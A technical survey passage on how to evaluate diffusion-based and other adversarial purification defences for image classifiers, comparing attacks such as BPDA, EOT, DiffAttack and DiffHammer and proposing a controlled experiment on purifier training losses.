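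Kang, Song and Li added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards differences between the image in the forward diffusion process and the image at the same time $t$ in the reverse process. This gives the attacker a useful signal partway through the purifier. Li and colleagues used PGD without such a term, with 200 steps, 20 noise draws per step and checkpointed gradients. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

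| Attack on DiffPure | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, oblivious | Classifier alone | 89.58% |
| BPDA with EOT | Identity in place of the purifier | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| DiffAttack | Checkpointing | 46.88% |
| PGD with EOT | Checkpointing | 45.83% |

The last row seems to come from a larger classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% and Lee and Kim 51.13%. Doubling the number of steps or noise draws didn't strengthen Li and colleagues' attack. With 100 denoising steps, attacking one image takes 400,000 passes through the denoising network.

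On ImageNet, at 4/255 and with a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure from 40.93% to 28.13%.

The extra loss term probably contributed little to DiffAttack's success, since Li and colleagues did as well without it. Nie and colleagues had already attacked the diffusion model alone, by maximising the pixel distance between its input and output. This left 85.04% accuracy, compared with 75.91% for the same attack on the whole system. Large pixel errors don't necessarily change the classifier's decision.

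One of Nie and colleagues' checks had also been misleading. The defence kept 85.42% accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack, well above the 70.64% it kept under AutoAttack. This gap shows only that their gradients were better than none, but they took it as evidence that gradient masking wasn't a problem. A more accurate gradient lowered the defence's accuracy by another 24 points.

Lee and Kim also attacked DISCO, the purifier trained only on an L1 pixel loss. It had kept about 47% accuracy under BPDA, but direct gradients reduced this to 0%.

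### The number of steps and the random noise

Nie and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure that adds noise at the start but none during denoising. Its robust accuracy was 39.86%, against 70.64% for the normal version, so fresh noise at every step seemed to add 31 points. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using exact gradients and found 41.21% without the fresh noise and 45.83% with it. The two studies used different samplers and probably different classifiers, but the drop from 31 points to about 5 is large enough to suggest that most of the 31 points came from the adjoint method giving poor gradients when noise is added during denoising.

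The number of steps mattered even less. When no fresh noise was added, Li and colleagues measured robustness of 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. The long denoising process increased the computation needed to attack DiffPure without making it more robust. In their tests, the one-step version took 0.06 seconds per image, compared with 4.42 seconds for the original.

### Pulling the output towards the input

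GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, steers each denoising step towards the input image to preserve its content, but that image also contains the perturbation. Lee and Kim compared two measures of similarity to the input, squared error and SSIM, which is based on local image structure. All attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
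| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions appear almost equally robust under BPDA. When the attack uses better gradients, the version that preserves clean images best is by far the least robust. All three use the same trained network, so the cause is the similarity measure added at test time. Defense-GAN had a similar problem when its search ran for too long and began to reproduce the perturbation.

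Lee and Kim then designed their own purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, with less noise in the early rounds. Its accuracy was 88.40% under BPDA and 55.82% under PGD with EOT. The best comparable classifier trained on attacked images reached 66.01% under PGD.

### When the attacker can try again

A classifier may label the same image correctly after one random purification and wrongly after the next. Most of the tests above purify each finished adversarial image only once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit an image and needs only one success, as with a login. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

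They also criticise EOT. Suppose the correct class leads by $2 - 4a$ for half of the noise draws and by $2 + 4a$ for the other half, where $a$ is how far the attacker moves the image. The average lead is 2 whatever $a$ is, so the averaged gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to move in. An attacker who ignores the second half and moves to $a = 0.6$ fools the classifier on every draw in the first half.

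DiffHammer looks for such a group at each step of the attack:

1. Purify the current image several times and compute the classifier's gradient for each result.
2. Estimate which purifications a single perturbation could fool together, and give those more weight.
3. Average the weighted gradients at the purifier's output.
4. Backpropagate this average through one representative purification, which saves the cost of going through all of them.

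Wang, Fu and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 image with ten purifications. At a limit of 4/255, they measured the following for DiffPure:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Correct all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA with EOT | 76.27% | 40.82% |
| PGD with EOT | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

The stricter way of counting matters much more than the new attack. The result under PGD falls by 29 points when one mistake in ten counts as a failure, while replacing PGD with DiffHammer lowers the average by about three points. DiffHammer is faster, though, coming close to its best result in 26 iterations where PGD needed 125.

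In the first row, DiffPure gets almost a quarter of the clean images wrong at least once in ten attempts, so the attack isn't responsible for all the failures in the last column. That column is the right measure only if the system allows repeated attempts.

### Smooth perturbations and majority votes

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report faults in every earlier implementation of checkpointing for diffusion purifiers. They corrected the gradients and ran the noise draws in parallel, which allowed up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. When they also counted several purifications of each image, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. The extra draws alone probably don't explain this result, since Li and colleagues gained almost nothing by going from 20 draws to 40.

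Kassis and colleagues found that the special features of DiffAttack and DiffHammer made these attacks weaker than standard ones with correct gradients. They explain this with a theorem that an ordinary gradient attack through the whole pipeline already steers the denoising network towards harmful outputs. They describe the network's weights as changing with the input, but the weights stay fixed and only the network's response changes. The theorem therefore mainly restates what differentiating through the purifier does, and the measured results are stronger evidence.

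To make DiffPure more reliable, one study purified several copies of each image and took a majority vote. The vote preserved some robustness against attacks with an ordinary limit on the perturbation. The study then broke the vote with a low-frequency attack, in which neighbouring pixels change together, and reported robust accuracy of about 0%.

DiffPure's noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels out when averaged over an area. Over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, noise of 41 levels per value shrinks to about five. A perturbation that brightens the whole patch by eight levels doesn't shrink, and the denoiser may treat it as part of the picture.

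*TARO* (2026), a paper on another diffusion purifier, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 noise draws and 100 steps. A version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0%. The test used only 64 images, with results averaged over three trials. The low-frequency attack is limited by a measure of visual similarity rather than a maximum change per value, so these results don't establish that either defence would fall to 0.0% at 8/255.

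Kassis and colleagues reject the idea that diffusion purifiers are safe because their outputs look like natural images. Räber and colleagues found some support for a weaker version in 2025, when they attacked purifiers that compress and reconstruct images and found that the ones with realistic reconstructions were harder to break. But DiffPure was also hard to break until attackers improved their gradients, so other groups need to test such a result repeatedly.

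### Training a diffusion model on attacked images

DiffPure's network is trained without attacked images. Li and colleagues used them to train the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM). ADBM starts from the same noisy attacked image as DiffPure, but its training target is the clean image.

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation and $T$ for the time at which purification starts. During training, the network receives

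$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n + \frac{\alpha_T(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_T)}\,\delta$$

and the loss is

$$L_b = \mathbb{E}\,\left\lVert n + \frac{\alpha_T\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{(1-\alpha_T)\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\delta - n_\theta(x_t, t)\right\rVert_2^2$$

At $t = T$, the input contains the whole perturbation $\delta$, scaled down along with the image. As $t$ falls to 0, the fraction of $\delta$ included in the input also falls to 0, so the network learns to remove it gradually. Without $\delta$, the loss is the ordinary noise-prediction loss.

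With $\alpha_T = 0.90$, the target at the start of purification is the noise plus about three times the perturbation $\delta$. Subtracting an estimate of this target and undoing the shrinking removes both. Li and colleagues prove that if the training loss reaches zero, a single denoising step restores the clean image. The result holds only for the kind of perturbations the loss covers, and an attacker looks for other kinds.

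They made these perturbations by attacking the classifier through the diffusion model. For each training image, they drew one time $t$ and one noise sample, estimated the clean image in a single step and classified it. They then used three steps of PGD to find a perturbation, limited to 8/255, that raised the classifier's error. Keeping $t$ and the noise fixed during these steps avoided averaging over many draws. They did not change the classifier's weights. Fine-tuning an existing diffusion model took about a tenth of its original training steps.

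Li and colleagues tested both purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using PGD with exact gradients and EOT. Each purifier ran five denoising steps without fresh noise. The perturbation limits were 8/255 for L-infinity, 12 for L1 and 1 for L2. For comparison, the last row shows results for a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks and tested with AutoAttack.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Average of the three attacks |
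|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.06% |

ADBM's average gain of 4.4 points is only about twice the spread between runs, but it also gained 5.2 points on SVHN, 3.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.0 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training used only L-infinity perturbations, yet robustness to L1 attacks rose just as much. On L-infinity attacks, the adversarially trained classifier was still 23 points better.

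An oblivious attack, which targets the classifier without the purifier, would have missed ADBM's improvement over DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 images attacked this way, DiffPure kept 90.16% accuracy and ADBM 90.39%. The tests on the whole pipeline purified each finished adversarial image only once, so both purifiers would presumably do worse against an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly.

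### What the classifier adds to training

ADBM uses the classifier to create its training attacks, but the classifier's output doesn't appear in the training loss $L_b$. When Li and colleagues generated the perturbations without the classifier, average robust accuracy was 50.1%, only one point above DiffPure. Most of ADBM's 4.4-point gain over DiffPure therefore depends on training attacks that target the classifier, even though the loss has the same form without them.

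Using the classifier wasn't enough on its own. When either $t$ or the noise varied while PGD searched for a perturbation, the average was 50.2%. Three steps of PGD probably can't find an effective perturbation if the purifier keeps changing. The ablation fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who improved older purifiers by changing only the training attacks.

ADBM can protect classifiers it wasn't trained with. Li and colleagues trained it with one WideResNet and placed it in front of a smaller one, where it averaged 52.9%, compared with 53.1% for a version trained with the smaller network and 48.8% for DiffPure. In front of a vision transformer, which is a quite different kind of network, the transferred version reached 43.2%, compared with 45.1% for a version trained with the transformer and 39.5% for DiffPure.

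### The Carlini-Wagner attack on a random purifier

Li and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack through both purifiers on CIFAR-10, with exact gradients, 1,000 steps and 20 noise draws per step.

| Attack with EOT | DiffPure | ADBM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| AutoAttack | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 60.8% | 63.3% |

DeepFool, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, stops just past the decision boundary, where the purifier's fresh noise in the final test can easily undo the attack. Li and colleagues don't report the confidence $\kappa$ they used, and a larger value might have made the Carlini-Wagner attack stronger. Their version had the purifier's exact gradients, but the robust accuracy they measured with it for DiffPure was still at least 14 points too high.

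## How to test a purifier

Adaptive attacks are often weak, as the Carlini-Wagner attack on DiffPure was. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines thirteen defences published at leading conferences. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found stronger attacks on all thirteen using existing techniques, and concluded that the problem was how designers had used them.

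They first read the defence's paper for reasons it might fail, then study the code. Next they try the simplest attack that would test their best guess, and if it fails, they use what they learn to design the next one. The final attack is usually plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. They prefer simple attacks because their failures are easier to explain. Designers of defences often reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what to change for the new one.

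### State what the attacker can do

The test begins with a list of what the attacker knows: the architecture, the weights, the training data and the distribution of any random choices. For a purifier, the list should also include how many times the attacker may submit the same image, since DiffPure's score fell by 29 points when a single mistake in ten submissions counted as a failure.

Athalye and colleagues advise against limiting the attacker's computing time. If two defences are equally robust but one takes ten times as long to attack, that one is no safer. This matters for diffusion purifiers, which can look robust because testers lack the computing time to run enough attack steps.

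### Attack purifier and classifier together

AID-purifier uses a network that estimates how likely an image is to be adversarial, and adjusts the image to lower that estimate. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, put it in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that on its own kept 49.3% accuracy under attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. With the purifier, accuracy was 56.0% under an oblivious attack but 43.8% under an attack on the whole pipeline. The purifier had probably made the classifier easier to attack, even though accuracy rose by almost seven points in the oblivious test.

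The AID-purifier paper also reports an adaptive attack, which did no better than its oblivious one. An attacker who knows about the defence should do better, so a result like this is a reason to distrust the adaptive attack.

### Choose a loss that measures progress

The attacker's loss should rise only when the attack comes closer to success. One of the thirteen defences computes a separate score for each class and picks the highest. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 0, with the first class correct, and the attack adds 10 to all of them. The designers' loss rises from 3 to 13, but the correct class still leads by 2. A loss based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class would not have changed.

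In another version of this defence, an ordinary classifier labels the image and a detector for the chosen class can reject it. The designers' attack raised the highest score of any wrong class's detector, but that may not be the detector that checks the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

For most purifiers, the margin loss on the logits of the purified image is the natural first choice of attack loss. Cross-entropy and DLR are alternatives. Extra terms are worth adding only if they make the attack stronger.

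### Check that the gradients are useful

Testers should use exact gradients wherever they can compute them. ADP is a purifier that adds noise to an image and removes it in ten differentiable steps. Its designers tested it using BPDA, with the identity function replacing the purifier in the backward pass, and measured 69.71% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through the real steps, averaged over 200 noise draws, and measured 33.7%.

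BPDA can often be improved when exact gradients are useless. Another purifier in the same study adjusts the image in several steps to lower a self-supervised loss, which needs no class labels. Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final image. This attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%, compared with the 51.02% its designers reported for the purifier.

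Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking:

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck. The designers of the self-supervised purifier had often found FGSM stronger than PGD.
2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can. Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on images made for a different model.
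3. **An attack with no distortion limit sometimes fails.** With an L-infinity limit of just 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. A deterministic system must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%.
4. **Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail.** If one of 100,000 random perturbations fools the classifier, adversarial examples probably fill a noticeable part of the allowed region. A search with useful gradients should have found one.
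5. **A larger limit doesn't help the attacker.** A limit of 16/255 permits every perturbation that 8/255 permits and many more, so the success rate should rise clearly.

Defense-GAN's first Carlini-Wagner results showed the third sign. But a defence can mask gradients without showing every sign. DiffPure, for example, didn't show the second.

### Average over randomness

ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and reconstructs them by treating the image as a matrix with missing entries. It then classifies the result with a network trained on such reconstructions. Its designers attacked it with PGD and BPDA, restarting the attack several times but not averaging the gradient over different random deletions.

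When Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ME-Net kept 35% accuracy, or 50% in a version with adversarial training. They then averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, which reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to train the network effectively.

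They also removed the purifier from the standard version and attacked the classifier alone, but couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, which is surprising for a network that had never trained on attacked images. Learning from damaged and reconstructed images seems to have made the classifier slightly robust, which may account for most of the 15% accuracy that remained.

The measured accuracy of a randomised defence depends on what the attacker averages. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images chosen at random. Its designers tested it by averaging several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had failed, and measured about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends at every step of the attack and measured 43.9%, close to the classifier's 42.5% without the defence.

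### Run the attack until it stops improving

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops making progress after a few steps, however many more it takes. Their version, APGD, halves the step size when progress slows and returns to the best image so far.

A practical check is to double the number of attack steps, restarts and random draws, one at a time, until accuracy stops falling. CAP-GAN's accuracy, for example, was still falling after forty steps of PGD.

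### Add transfer and gradient-free attacks

Adversarial images made for another model can reveal weaknesses that poor gradients hide, but testers have to choose that model carefully. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that adversarial examples transfer well between adversarially trained classifiers, but poorly from adversarially trained classifiers to ordinary ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a similar transfer pattern among robust image encoders. To test a purifier in front of a robust classifier, testers therefore need adversarial images made for other robust models.

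AutoAttack can be misleading here because it returns the original image whenever it fails. Croce, Gowal and colleagues show the effect on a defence that adds a layer based on a differential equation to a robust classifier. The classifier alone kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, so more than half of the images AutoAttack returned were clean. The defence scored 60.9% on these images. It scored only 52.2% on images from APGD, which returns its best attempt even if that attempt failed on the original classifier.

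This problem hardly affects DISCO and MAEP, whose tests used ordinary classifiers that AutoAttack breaks almost completely, but a related problem might. AutoAttack isn't designed to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong class once it has succeeded, so its images may be easier to purify than those from an attack designed to transfer.

Gradient-free attacks are a useful check on deterministic purifiers. One defence in the 2022 study adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer, which flattens the gradients but almost never changes the answer. Its reported accuracy was 79.2%. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with 10,000 queries, both with the defence and without it. Gradient-free attacks work poorly against random defences, where the answer can change between queries.

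### Report accuracy against distortion

The result should be a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation limit, because testing at a single limit can hide large differences. At each limit, an image counts as correctly classified only if every attack failed on it. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% when both are counted.

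The curve should start at zero distortion, and the plot should also mark the classifier's clean accuracy without the purifier for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench, the most widely used ranking of robust classifiers, includes no ordinary classifiers, so readers can't see how much accuracy the robust ones lose.

### What standard test suites miss

AutoAttack is a good minimum test, but it can't adjust to an unusual defence such as k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest responses in each layer of a network. Small changes to the image change which responses survive, so gradients are of little use. AutoAttack reduced this defence's accuracy to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

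A fixed suite of attacks sometimes does at least as well as a tailored attack. Croce and Hein tested ME-Net with the version of AutoAttack for random defences, which left 18.2% accuracy for the standard version of ME-Net and 26.3% for the adversarially trained one. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues had left 15% and 32%, so the suite was weaker against the standard version but stronger against the adversarially trained one, although the two studies may have tested different trained networks.

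RobustBench avoids many of these difficulties by restricting which defences can enter:

- Gradients must generally not be zero, because gradient-free attacks are usually weaker and BPDA needs a different stand-in for each defence.
- The system must be deterministic. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it complicates the definition of robust accuracy, because the same image can get different labels.
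- The system must not run an optimisation for each image, because differentiating through one is difficult or very expensive.

An image-to-image purifier such as APE-GAN satisfies all three rules, but Defense-GAN breaks the third and DiffPure breaks the second. The rules make the ranking more reliable but exclude many purifiers. A purifier's absence from RobustBench is therefore no evidence against it, but its designers have to find a suitable attack themselves.

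### Purifiers that optimise at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues did this for nine defences that adapt to each image, seven of which change the image itself. The table gives their results for those seven on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column compares the time needed to classify an image with and without the defence.

| How the defence changes the image | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Time |
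|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the cross-entropy summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Lowers a self-supervised loss | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Lowers an estimate that the image is adversarial (AID-purifier) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
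| Lowers a contrastive loss, using other images for comparison | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it (ADP) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every score fell, and where the classifier was already robust, the purifier either made no difference or did slight harm. The evidence for a real improvement is strongest for ADP, because its classifier had no robustness of its own, but the attack on it took only ten steps, and a longer one might have succeeded more often. The most effective attack also differed between defences, so Croce, Gowal and colleagues recommend a sequence of tests instead of a new standard suite.

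### Automating the search for an attack

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but AI agents have since made some progress. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of published defences and asked language-model agents to break them. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half its clean value.

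The agents worked in four stages: getting the defence to run in the required form, obtaining gradients, attacking with FGSM, and attacking with an iterative method. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively. Of the 20 failures after the first stage, nine happened because the agent couldn't obtain gradients, and most of the rest because the gradients were useless. One agent got around a non-differentiable step by writing a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

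In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37%. The same group broke 87% of a set of simplified defences written as exercises. These results are for 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Even in the earlier tests, an attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so an agent is a cheap addition to testing by hand.

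*Claudini* (2026) argues that automated attack research should become the minimum standard for testing defences. In that work, agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) automatically screens defences for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of its warnings were correct. That figure doesn't measure how many masked defences the screen misses, which matters more to a tester deciding whether to stop testing.

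### When an oblivious test is enough

Some systems do face attackers who don't know about the purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies AI agents that read web pages, where someone who controls a page can perturb what the agent sees without knowing how the agent processes it. Simple defences help in this setting. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with mild random noise, and both lowered accuracy on clean pages by about three points. When the attacker knew which transformation the agent used, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively. The test used only 60 pages, but these drops are well outside the margin of error.

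An oblivious test suits the first attacker. An owner who can keep the transformation secret, and change it quickly if it leaks, could reasonably rely on its result. But Tramèr and colleagues consider a naïve attacker easy to stop, and would move such results to an appendix as a basic check. Publishing results for both attackers would serve either kind of reader, because the difference shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

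Neither test can prove that a purifier is safe, because another attack may succeed where these fail. Repeated failures by capable, independent attackers are better evidence. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from Mądry and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, and Croce and Hein measured 44.04% two years later. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell by 24 points in about a year. A checklist of tests can't replace this kind of scrutiny. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes its own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warns that following it blindly would probably do harm.

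### An experiment to compare training losses

Most comparisons of purifier losses either use only oblivious attacks or change the network or training images along with the loss. Zhou and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but removed terms from a single loss instead of comparing different ones. Scores from separate papers can't replace a direct comparison. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini likens comparing such scores to preferring a simple network with 99% accuracy on MNIST over a ResNet with 95% on CIFAR.

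A fair experiment would use CIFAR-10, one ordinary classifier with fixed weights and one image-to-image purifier. The purifier should be deterministic and differentiable, so that testers need neither BPDA nor averaging. Only the training loss would change:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pixel | $\lVert G(x') - x \rVert_1$ |
| Pixel and discriminator | $\lVert G(x') - x \rVert_1 - \lambda \log D(G(x'))$ |
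| Logit | $\lVert Z(G(x')) - Z(x) \rVert_1$ |
| Class label | $-\log f(G(x'))_y$ |

All four purifiers would train on the same clean images and the same PGD attacks on the bare classifier, for the same number of updates. A second series would replace these attacks with new ones computed through the current purifier, using the same attack loss for all four. The second series is necessary because changing only the training attacks improved robustness in earlier experiments.

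The test would then run APGD against each purifier, both on the classifier alone and on the whole pipeline, with cross-entropy and margin-type losses. The perturbation limits should range from 1/255 to 16/255. At 8/255, APE-GAN and the guided denoiser both had almost no accuracy left against attacks using exact gradients, so testing only at that limit could miss a difference between training losses.

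Training each version from five random seeds would take 20 purifiers per series. If runs with the same loss typically vary by two points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.3$ points. A gap of less than about three points could easily be due to chance. With six pairs of losses to compare, a threshold of about four points would be safer.

| Result | What it would mean |
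|---|---|
| The losses differ under oblivious attacks, but all fail at small limits under adaptive ones | The loss affects how well old attacks transfer, not how robust the system is |
| The losses rank the same way under both attacks, with clear gaps | The loss has a real effect, and oblivious tests can help choose one |
| The order reverses under adaptive attacks | Choosing a loss by oblivious tests makes the system easier to attack |
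| The losses differ under adaptive attacks only in the second series | The loss matters once the training attacks include the purifier |
| The losses don't differ clearly under either attack | Differences between published purifiers probably come from their networks, training images or random seeds |

The purifier that appears to do best under adaptive attacks would need one more check. All the purifiers share a network design and a classifier, so testers can try the images made to attack each one on all the others. If images made for the pixel version fool the logit version more often than images made for the logit version do, the attack on the logit version missed some adversarial examples, and the logit version's score is too high.

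The experiment should also include a second purifier design. Under oblivious attacks, a pixel loss worked well for DISCO but not for the U-Net from Liao and colleagues, so the best loss may depend on the network.
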